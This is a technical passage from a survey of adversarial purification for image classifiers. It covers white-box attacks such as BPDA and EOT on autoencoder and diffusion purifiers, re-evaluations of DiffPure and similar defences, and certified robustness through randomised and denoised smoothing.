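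Using only one round of the cipher is a compromise. Accuracy already fell markedly as the number of rounds increased, and under the full cipher, changing a single bit would completely change the 16-byte block that contains it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works because file types differ so much from one another, and do not know whether it would work on harder tasks. Photographs look like a poor candidate, particularly with a reconstructor, because denoising relies on the resemblance between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling would largely destroy.

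### What a secret buys, and for how long

How much protection comes from hiding part of the pipeline depends on how many substitutes an attacker needs to cover the possible versions of that part. Hiding the autoencoders' parameters protects little, because 32 small substitute networks were enough to defeat MagNet. Replacing the defender's autoencoders with new ones would probably not help for long either. The attacker's perturbations exploit what all such networks have in common, so the same substitutes could work against the replacements.

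Hiding settings makes the attacker do more work, up to training thousands of networks in the Magika study, but each informative answer from the live system reduces that work. A secret key is much harder to guess this way. However, it protects only against attacks that rely on substitutes, and Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who could work directly against the target did better. The key also stops protecting the system as soon as it leaks, and replacing it requires training a new classifier, so the owner loses the convenience that made purification attractive.

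These studies measured the effort an attack takes in networks trained, queries sent or bytes changed, and none measured how many days or months the protection lasts. How soon someone makes that effort depends on what a successful attack is worth. If the autoencoder has a public design and ordinary training data, the effort is small enough that the owner should plan for an attacker who has a close copy of the whole pipeline.

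## What happens when the attacker knows the whole pipeline?

An attacker who has the parameters of the whole pipeline doesn't need substitute networks. The attacker can look directly for the perturbation that does most damage on average over the random draws:

maximise E_t[L(f(r(t(x + δ))), y)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class and L is the classification loss. The attacker knows everything in this expression except the draw that the system will make. Attacks such as PGD solve problems of this kind by following the gradient, so the result of a white-box test depends largely on whether the evaluator can compute a useful gradient.

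### Treating the reconstructor and the classifier as one network

When r and f are ordinary neural networks and nothing is random, the chain rule gives the gradient at once:

∇ₓL(f(r(x))) = J(x)ᵀ∇L(f(z)) at z = r(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the reconstructor. The software that trains networks computes this product automatically.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested APE-GAN this way. Its generator G learns from FGSM examples to turn attacked images back into clean-looking ones, so it is not a clean-trained reconstructor. For a target class k, they minimised

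‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·max(maxᵢ≠ₖ Z(G(x′))ᵢ − Z(G(x′))ₖ, 0),

where Z gives the classifier's raw scores. The second term stays positive until the classifier assigns the rebuilt image to class k. The only difference from an attack on the bare classifier is that G(x′) takes the place of x′ in the scores.

The attack succeeded on every image. APE-GAN raised the mean L2 distortion the attack needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then measured how far the images were from their originals before and after reconstruction. The mean distance was 4.3 before and 5.8 after, so the generator made the damage about 35% larger. Faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced. (Both distances exceed the distortions just given, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the comparison between them is informative.)

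In theory, even the best denoiser can amplify a perturbation. In the earlier example with clean data at −1 and +1, it has a slope of 4 halfway between them, so it makes a small perturbation there about four times larger. An oblivious attacker would reach that point only by chance, whereas a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the combined network towards it.

### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

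The chain rule fails for some preprocessing steps. The output of rounding, for example, stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Other defences run a long search whose gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. They stop an attack from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

Their remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real step forwards, and on the way back it uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the preprocessing roughly returns its input, the natural choice is the identity, which gives

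∇ₓf(r(t(x))) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = r(t(x)).

Rounding to the nearest 0.1 has a slope of 0 at nearly every point, but its average slope is 1, because raising the input by 0.5 also raises the output by 0.5. The identity function matches this average, since its slope is 1 everywhere. The same reasoning applies to any pipeline in which r(t(x)) stays close to x. A purifier has to stay close to x on clean images to preserve accuracy, and the closer it stays, the better the identity tends to approximate the pipeline.

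The attacker has to keep the real step in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, their attack on the PixelDefend defence failed completely.

The identity can still be a poor guess, because r(x) ≈ x on clean images does not imply that the derivative of r is close to the identity. For example, the linear autoencoder with 50 directions reproduces images near the manifold almost exactly, but its Jacobian is UUᵀ, which discards most directions. With a linear classifier behind it, a BPDA attacker would follow the classifier's weights w, as an oblivious attacker does. In the earlier calculation with random weights, this attack achieved about 6.4% of the original effect, compared with 25% for an attacker with the true gradient.

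Wang and colleagues found something similar in real purifiers. BPDA works well on blurring and JPEG compression, which stay close to the identity function, but is much less effective on diffusion purifiers, which change the structure of even a clean image.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for the most probable image near the input. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and dismissed an attack on the whole pipeline as impractical. Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 9% using BPDA, with the identity function as the approximation of the defence in the backward pass.

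Defense-GAN instead searches for the nearest image that a generator network can produce. It was too inaccurate on CIFAR-10 to test there, so they attacked it on MNIST. They first found adversarial digits that the generator itself could produce. A perfect search would return these digits unchanged, so the principle behind the defence offers no protection against them. The real search often settled on a different digit, which disrupted this attack. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The 55% accuracy that remained therefore seems to come more from errors in the search than from the manifold argument.

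### Averaging gradients over the random draws

A gradient computed for one random draw contains a part that helps only on that draw. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over n draws at each step:

∇ₓE_t[L(f(r(t(x))), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f(r(tᵢ(x))), y).

For example, suppose each draw's gradient is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a draw-specific part of length 3, and the draw-specific parts are perpendicular to one another and to the common part. With one draw, the step's component in the common direction is 32% of its length. Averaging the gradients raises this to 83% with 20 draws and 90% with 40.

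Xie and colleagues, who designed random resizing and padding, had tried an attack that used a small fixed set of patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally got right. They considered a larger set computationally impossible. But the attacker doesn't need to cover all 12,528 patterns, because a few fresh ones at each step are enough to estimate the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a limit of 0.031 and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

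They also broke the transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues. EOT alone was enough to break cropping, but quilting and pixel dropping with total-variation minimisation each required both EOT and BPDA. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, where the attacker did not differentiate through the randomiser, the strongest defence had kept over 60% accuracy. Under the new attack, accuracy was 0% at the smallest perturbation limit used in those tests.

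Gao and colleagues found that several randomised defences lacked enough randomness to resist even ordinary PGD without EOT. This is probably because PGD takes many small steps, each with a fresh random draw, so the parts of the gradient specific to each draw partly cancel over the run.

Attacking ME-Net did require averaging gradients over random masks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences, including ME-Net. Nearly all had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. ME-Net's designers had used BPDA with many steps and several restarts, but they computed the gradient at each step from a single mask. This made the gradient noisy, and restarting does not fix that because the gradients in every run are equally noisy.

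Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated a version of ME-Net with a different matrix-completion algorithm. When the attack used one mask per step, accuracy at 8/255 was 35%. Averaging over 40 masks reduced it to 15%. The adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. Adding ME-Net had made that classifier less robust, probably because it trained on examples from a weak attack. The version that minimises the nuclear norm retained 13% accuracy.

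Tramèr and colleagues also examined where the remaining 15% came from. They found that the completion algorithm changed little, since its output was almost identical to the masked image. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, which is remarkable for a network never trained on adversarial examples. Training on masked images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, which would account for much of the accuracy the full defence retained.

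The original evaluation of Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, contained a different averaging mistake. The defence blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's scores. Its designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the model without the defence.

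### Getting past a detector at the same time

If the system also rejects images whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the attacker has to keep the error below that threshold while fooling the classifier. The usual method is to add a penalty to the attack's loss for exceeding the threshold, as in the attack on MagNet.

A detector can look strong because the attack used to test it has a badly chosen objective. Tramèr and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 defence with ten adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. After the classifier predicts a class, the system rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the predicted class's detector affects the decision, so this attack could end up raising a score that didn't matter. Tramèr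 and colleagues, who had initially expected the defence to hold, ran a separate attack for each wrong class, which first made the classifier predict that class and then raised the matching detector's score. At a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

Even with the right terms in the loss, a step that fools the classifier may raise the detector's score, and the next step may undo the gain. Orthogonal projected gradient descent avoids this conflict. If g_f is the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d is the gradient of the detector's score, the attack steps along

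g = g_f − (g_f·g_d / ‖g_d‖₂²) g_d.

This removes the part of g_f that would change the detector's score, so a small step along g raises the classifier's loss and leaves the score almost unchanged. When the detector rejects the image, the attack swaps the roles of the two gradients, lowering the detector's score while holding the classifier's loss steady.

How much the detector slows the attack depends on the angle between the gradients. If g_f = (2, 1) and g_d = (1, 1), then g = (0.5, −0.5), and the classifier's loss rises 68% more slowly per unit of distance than without the detector. If the gradients are perpendicular, the detector does not slow the attack.

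For a linear autoencoder that serves as both reconstructor and detector, the gradients of the classifier's loss and the reconstruction error are perpendicular, because the directions that raise the reconstruction error never reach the classifier. In a nonlinear network the two gradients may overlap, and an evaluator would have to measure by how much.

Attackers can also imitate an ordinary image. They pick a natural image x* from another class and look for an x′ close to x whose internal features match those of x*. Any detector that relies on those features then receives nearly the same values as it would for x*. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors.

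### DiffPure and its re-evaluations

Among reconstructors trained only on clean data, diffusion models have given the best white-box results. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps. With a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, stopping after 100 turns x + δ into roughly

0.95(x + δ) + 0.32n,

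where n is standard Gaussian noise. These models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06, and the noise is more than five times as large as the biggest change to any pixel. At each reverse step, the network estimates the noise and removes part of it, and the usual version also adds a little fresh noise.

A single pass through a denoiser returns an average of plausible images, which is often blurred. Repeated small denoising steps end at one plausible sharp image, which suits a classifier trained on sharp photographs. Under BPDA and EOT attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was at least 11 points higher than the earlier purifiers it was compared with.

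Computing an exact gradient through the reverse steps takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the network's intermediate values at every step. The DiffPure paper instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a differential equation backwards, and combined it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

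Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. When they attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT, it kept 74.4% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. Errors in the adjoint gradients had therefore accounted for almost 28 points of apparent robustness. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left 63.6% accuracy, and BPDA left 81.5%, so the choice of attack mattered about as much.

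Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that keeps its output close to the input, dropped from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. DISCO, the fixed purifier in the PuriDefense experiment, dropped from 47.2% to 0.0%.

Later evaluations lowered the estimate of DiffPure's robustness again. *ADBM* (2024) ran PGD with the full gradient and many random draws. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used DiffHammer, an attack that looks for the random paths on which a purifier is most vulnerable. *TARO* (2026) used DiffBreak, which makes smooth, large-scale changes and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them inconspicuous. All the results below are for CIFAR-10.

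| Source | Attack on DiffPure | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, as cited by *ADBM* | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, 8/255 | Larger | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with surrogate gradients and 20 draws, 8/255 | Larger | 51.1% |
| Lee and Kim | The same | Smaller | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with full gradients and many draws | Apparently the larger | 45.8% |
| Collaert and colleagues | DiffHammer, average over ten submissions | Smaller | 40.6% |
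| Collaert and colleagues | DiffHammer, correct on all ten submissions | Smaller | 17.7% |
| *TARO* | DiffBreak, no ordinary norm limit | Smaller | 0.0% |

The drop from 71% to about 50% is far too large to be chance. The later drops are less certain because Lee and Kim, *ADBM*, and Collaert and colleagues each attacked samples of 512 images, which gives a margin of error of about four points. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites the 45.8% figure and accepts that the first evaluation overestimated DiffPure.

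The last row of the table measures something different, because the attacker may change pixels by more than 8/255 as long as the picture looks similar. The result still agrees with the theory, because a denoiser keeps the directions in which clean images vary most, and these include smooth changes across large areas. *TARO* reports that its purifier kept 90.1% accuracy under the same kind of attack. That gap may overstate TARO's advantage, since the attack targets ordinary diffusion purifiers and one designed for TARO might do much better.

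By these measurements, DiffPure is weaker than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With the smaller classifier, Lee and Kim list accuracy under attack as 66.0% for a leading adversarially trained network, 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for an improved version that purifies each image eight times. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure came close to the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, with 38.7% against 39.1%, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 71.5% against 63.9%. However, the ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so DiffPure's 38.7% may be too high.

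### Where a diffusion purifier's protection comes from

The manifold argument implies that a purifier protects the classifier by removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this with an attacker who also knows the random draws. It concludes that diffusion purifiers cannot remove perturbations aimed at known draws and depend on randomness to keep the attacker away from the most effective directions. Wang and colleagues mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found a compatible result. Purification mostly suppressed or redirected the changes and rarely restored the original response.

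Randomness still protects the model if the attacker cannot predict the draws. This protection is limited because the attacker can optimise an image to work on average across draws and then submit it several times.

GDMP illustrates the conflict between robustness and invariance. It adds guidance, a term in each reverse step that pulls the result towards the input. Lee and Kim compared guidance based on mean squared error with guidance based on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

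| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raised clean accuracy by up to about 6 points but lowered robust accuracy by up to about 32. Almost none of that drop appeared under BPDA, so a designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen the SSIM version, which is the easiest to attack.

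The amount of noise involves a similar trade-off. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise were vulnerable, partly because a short process makes gradients easier to compute. With a lot of noise, the purifier could no longer recover the image, and both robust and clean accuracy fell. In Lee and Kim's tests, robust accuracy peaked at about 200 of the 1,000 noise steps.

Purification doesn't combine well with adversarial training either. One adversarially trained classifier in their study had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a diffusion purifier with 100 noise steps, and 53.0% with 200. Kim and colleagues had seen the same effect with a plain autoencoder. An adversarially trained classifier already tolerates small perturbations, so the purifier helps it less, but the purifier's distortions still cause errors.

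### How the ranking changes when the attacker knows

FlowPure allows an unusually direct comparison between unaware and aware attackers. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move images along straight lines. For an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁, the points on the line are xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁, with s running from 0 to 1. The network v learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

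E‖v(xₛ, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖₂².

At test time, the system starts from the submitted image and follows the predicted direction in small steps. This version uses no randomness and trains on adversarial examples whose perturbation limits range from zero to a maximum.

A second version learns to turn pure Gaussian noise into clean images, without training on attacks. At test time it mixes 85% of the image with 15% noise, then moves this mixture step by step towards a clean image, adding fresh noise at every step, so it belongs to the same family as DiffPure. Collaert and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, with the results below.

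| System | Clean accuracy | Unaware attacker, PGD | Aware attacker, BPDA | Aware attacker, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 0.04% | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD examples | 96.0% | 92.2% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, trained on Gaussian noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 74.0% | 43.1% |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 71.7% | 40.6% |

The version trained on PGD examples has the highest robust accuracy against the unaware attacker and loses no clean accuracy, but it is almost as weak as the undefended classifier against DiffHammer. It always maps a given image to the same output, so an attacker with its parameters has no randomness to average over.

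The random systems kept more accuracy, but their results varied widely between images. The Gaussian version labelled 21.9% of attacked images correctly on all ten submissions. If every image had an independent 43% chance of a correct label each time, almost none would have been labelled correctly every time. Some images are therefore labelled correctly on nearly every draw, and others hardly ever.

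Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full gradient access, and that adversarial training remains more effective against such an attacker. They argue that researchers should focus more on attackers who don't know about the purifier, because real attackers often interact very little with the system. This seems reasonable for a low-value target. But the 1.2% result means the protection of their most accurate version depends almost entirely on the attacker's ignorance, and an attacker can often afford to train a close copy of a published purifier.

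### Why white-box results can mislead in either direction

Memory and time limit how well anyone can attack a large purifier. Lee and Kim could differentiate through at most 20 reverse steps with 40 GB of memory. *ADBM* avoided this limit with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes longer because it stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. *Keep It Real* tested a weaker diffusion purifier with only nine steps, and its successful attack still took two days on two A100 processors. Estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 attack steps. An earlier attack with a different type of network had failed, apparently because that network could not reproduce the large variation in the purifier's outputs.

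Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence does not become more robust because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one, though defenders sometimes present this extra computation as a form of security. An owner may still value the delay as a deterrent, but it should not count towards robust accuracy.

Defenders can also reasonably object that some tests are too harsh. A result for a nine-step purifier may not apply to the full version. If an attack counts as successful when the system is wrong at least once in ten submissions, the count includes errors that the attacker didn't cause. DiffPure labelled 73.7% of clean images correctly in all ten submissions, so its 17.7% under DiffHammer should be compared with that figure, not with 90.0%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness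 in these tests.

A more exact gradient does not always make the attack stronger, either. When the defence purified each image five times in a row, Lee and Kim's strongest attack differentiated through only three rounds. An evaluator therefore has to try several approximations and report the lowest accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues list four signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons:

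- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

The sparse encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues shows a version of the second sign, since perturbations computed through a separate decoder did far more damage than those computed through the defence's own approximate gradient. Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should clearly beat an oblivious one, and treat similar results from both as a warning.

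Testing has improved. *NADD*, a diffusion defence from 2026, follows Lee and Kim's advice closely by differentiating through all 38 of its reverse steps and averaging over 20 draws. But the designers of a defence are still usually the first to attack it, and the thirteen cases of 2020 show how often a sincere attempt can optimise the wrong objective.

### Reconstructors that still need an adaptive test

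The designers' tests of ComDefend, IMPure and the AEAE detector used only perturbations computed on a classifier without the reconstructor. The attack on Song and colleagues' autoencoder for object detection used no gradients. The reported accuracies are therefore almost no evidence of how these defences would perform against a white-box attacker.

These systems do not look especially hard to test. ComDefend's rounding step blocks the gradient, but BPDA could use the smooth sigmoid that replaces rounding during training. IMPure consists of ordinary network layers with added noise, so backpropagation with EOT should work directly. A test of AEAE would need an objective that covers both of its signals, the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output.

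APuDAE has been only partly tested against an attacker who knows the whole pipeline. Its designers tried two adaptive attacks, but neither followed the gradient through the repeated adjustments to the image. DiffPure's first evaluation also relied on an inaccurate gradient through a repeated process, so APuDAE's lowest reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, 50.7%, could fall considerably under an attack that uses the full gradient.

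## Can randomising and then reconstructing give a proven guarantee?

A pipeline that adds Gaussian noise to an image, rebuilds it and then classifies it can have a proven guarantee if it takes a vote over many noisy copies. This method is called randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the strongest guarantee the method can give with Gaussian noise. The guarantee is a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer, even if a white-box attacker has unlimited computing time.

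### The certified radius

Let h be any function that takes an image and returns a class. Cohen and colleagues use it to define a smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c for which P(h(x + n) = c) is highest,

where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for x and for every x + δ with

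‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst possible h. Among all functions that give the top class on a share p of the noisy copies of x, it asks which one gives that class least often on noisy copies of x + δ. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the share falls to

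Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the top class from 90% of the votes to 61%, but no further. Because this worst classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then normally another 100,000 to find a 99.9% confidence lower bound on that class's probability. If the bound is above one half, the system returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

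Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, whereas testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

A deployed system receives only the perturbed image x + δ, but the certificate is still useful. If g is constant within R of the submitted image, and the attacker moved the image by less than R, then g would have given the clean image x the same answer, although that answer may be wrong.

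### Why noise hides a perturbation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It measures how well noise hides a perturbation. For noisy copies of x and of x + δ, it is

2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1.

Along the direction of δ, the noisy copies of the clean and attacked inputs form two bell curves with standard deviation σ, whose centres are ‖δ‖₂ apart. In every other direction the two distributions are identical. The best way to tell them apart is therefore to cut halfway between the centres. A share Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) of the clean copies falls on the clean side, and so does a share 1 − Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) of the attacked copies. The difference between these shares is the formula above.

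For ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5, the distance is 0.68 at σ = 0.25 and 0.20 at σ = 1. Suppose an observer who knows x and δ receives one noisy image and must decide whether it was made from x or x + δ. If both are equally likely, the observer can be right at most 84% of the time at σ = 0.25 and 60% at σ = 1.

No later processing can improve on this, because any test on a network's output is also a test on its input. At a distance of 0.20, the perturbation can therefore change the probability of any class by at most 20 percentage points. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states smoothing guarantees in this general form, where the distance between two noise distributions limits how much the output distribution of any function applied afterwards can change.

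Total variation alone would give a somewhat smaller radius than Cohen and colleagues' theorem. A class with 90% of the votes is sure to keep its majority while the total variation distance is below 0.4, which at σ = 0.5 means a perturbation shorter than 0.52. The theorem gives 0.64 because it also uses the value of p. The halfway cut is the event whose probability changes most, and for a perturbation of length 0.5 its probability on clean copies is only 69%. If an event has a probability of 90% on clean copies, that probability cannot change by as much.

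### What this requires of the reconstructor

The theorem applies to this defence with h(z) = f(r(z)), where z is the noisy image. It makes no assumptions about h, which may even be random, so the guarantee holds whatever the reconstructor r does after the noise. A bad reconstructor lowers p, which means smaller radii and more abstentions, but it does not make the certificates false.

The reconstructor therefore only has to restore noisy copies of clean images well enough for f to classify them, which is close to what a denoising autoencoder learns from clean data. It doesn't have to detect or remove δ. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the manifold argument's uncertain claim about where adversarial examples lie.

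The guarantee depends on where the noise enters. Everything after the noise may use only the noisy copy, so APuDAE, which keeps the submitted image and adjusts it, does not qualify. An autoencoder that adds noise only after its encoder does not qualify either, unless there is also a bound on how far δ moves the encoder's output. DiffPure adds noise first but has no such guarantee, because it was tested only with attacks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does use the submitted image to guide the later denoising steps, but it adds noise to that guidance and limits the total guidance with a privacy budget.

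### Denoised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, so their method loses the practical advantage of purification, which is that it works with an existing classifier. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept an existing classifier and put a trained denoiser in front of it. Lécuyer and colleagues had already combined denoising autoencoders with smoothing, but they trained the classifier further afterwards.

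Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses. The first is the usual squared error of a denoising autoencoder. The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the rebuilt image and the label the classifier gives the clean image. This loss penalises the denoiser only for errors that affect the label. Neither loss uses adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, training with the stability loss from the start gave the best certified accuracy.

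If the owner cannot compute gradients through the classifier, they can compute the stability loss on substitute classifiers instead. Salman and colleagues did this to certify predictions from four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's.

The table shows their results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed system in brackets.

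| System | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) |
| Denoiser trained with substitute classifiers | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) |
| Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) |

The denoiser makes it possible to certify a classifier that otherwise fails on noisy images. But at radius 1.0, its certified accuracy is well under half of what retraining the classifier gives.

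### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, closed much of that gap by using a published diffusion model as the denoiser, with no further training. A diffusion model expects an image in the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·n, where α falls as the noise level rises and n is standard Gaussian noise. They therefore choose the step at which

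σ² = (1 − α)/α,

multiply the noisy image by √α, and ask the model for its estimate of the clean image. One pass is enough.

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on the sharper images from the usual many-step process than on those from a single pass, because the many-step process adds details that were not in the original. But a sampler that takes several steps without adding fresh noise did better than a single pass, raising one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.

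Training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels also helped, even when the system used only one level. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly with a denoiser trained on the full range, 60.1% with one trained only at σ = 0.5, and 16.2% with one trained only at σ = 0.25.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined the diffusion model with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on its own. They certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table's second and third columns come from the formulas above, and the third assumes that the classifier gives every copy the same label.

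| Noise σ | Total variation distance at ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5 | Largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%. Some of the improvement comes from a better classifier, trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5 with a classifier trained on extra data, and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues had reached 41%, so around two thirds of the gain over their result remains without the extra data.

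Diffusion denoisers help less at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, whereas the best classifier trained for smoothing reached 23.4%. They suspect that the denoiser fills in very noisy images with content from the wrong class.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. If n is the true noise and n̂ is the model's estimate of it, both with standard deviation 1, the rebuilt image is

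x + σ(n − n̂).

Their method searches for noise that makes this error most harmful to the classifier and trains the classifier on the resulting images. Their reported certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is the highest in the next table, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about nine points.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ separately for each image. In general this would break the guarantee, because an attacker could change σ. They prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant around the image, and they certify this with a second smoothed network that predicts σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

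DensePure (2022) denoises the input in several steps and takes a vote among the results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still ranks it first in its ImageNet comparison.

| System, on ImageNet | Is the classifier unchanged? | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Yes | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
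| DensePure | Yes | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | No | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | No | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The last row understates Sun and colleagues' result because it describes one system at every radius, while at least the Carlini and Hedayatnia rows use the best noise level for each radius. Still, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ of 0.5, in their own tests, certified more images than Sun and colleagues' system at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Choosing σ for each image is worthwhile mainly for an owner who also needs some protection at larger radii.

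The strongest denoisers are slow. In the 2026 comparison, DensePure took about 36 minutes per ImageNet image, Carlini and colleagues' method took 26, and smoothing without a denoiser took 3. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to classify noisy images directly, using pairs of images with different amounts of the same noise. They report certified accuracy 5.3 points higher on average than that of diffusion-based methods, with about one 85th of the computation. If this result holds, a separate reconstructor may not be the best way to get a certificate, though it is still the way to get one for an existing classifier.

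### Sampling, abstentions and clean accuracy

The number of copies limits the radius that can be guaranteed, however robust the image is. If all N copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). The largest possible radius is then 1.50σ with 100 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies takes ten times the work but raises the limit by less than a fifth.

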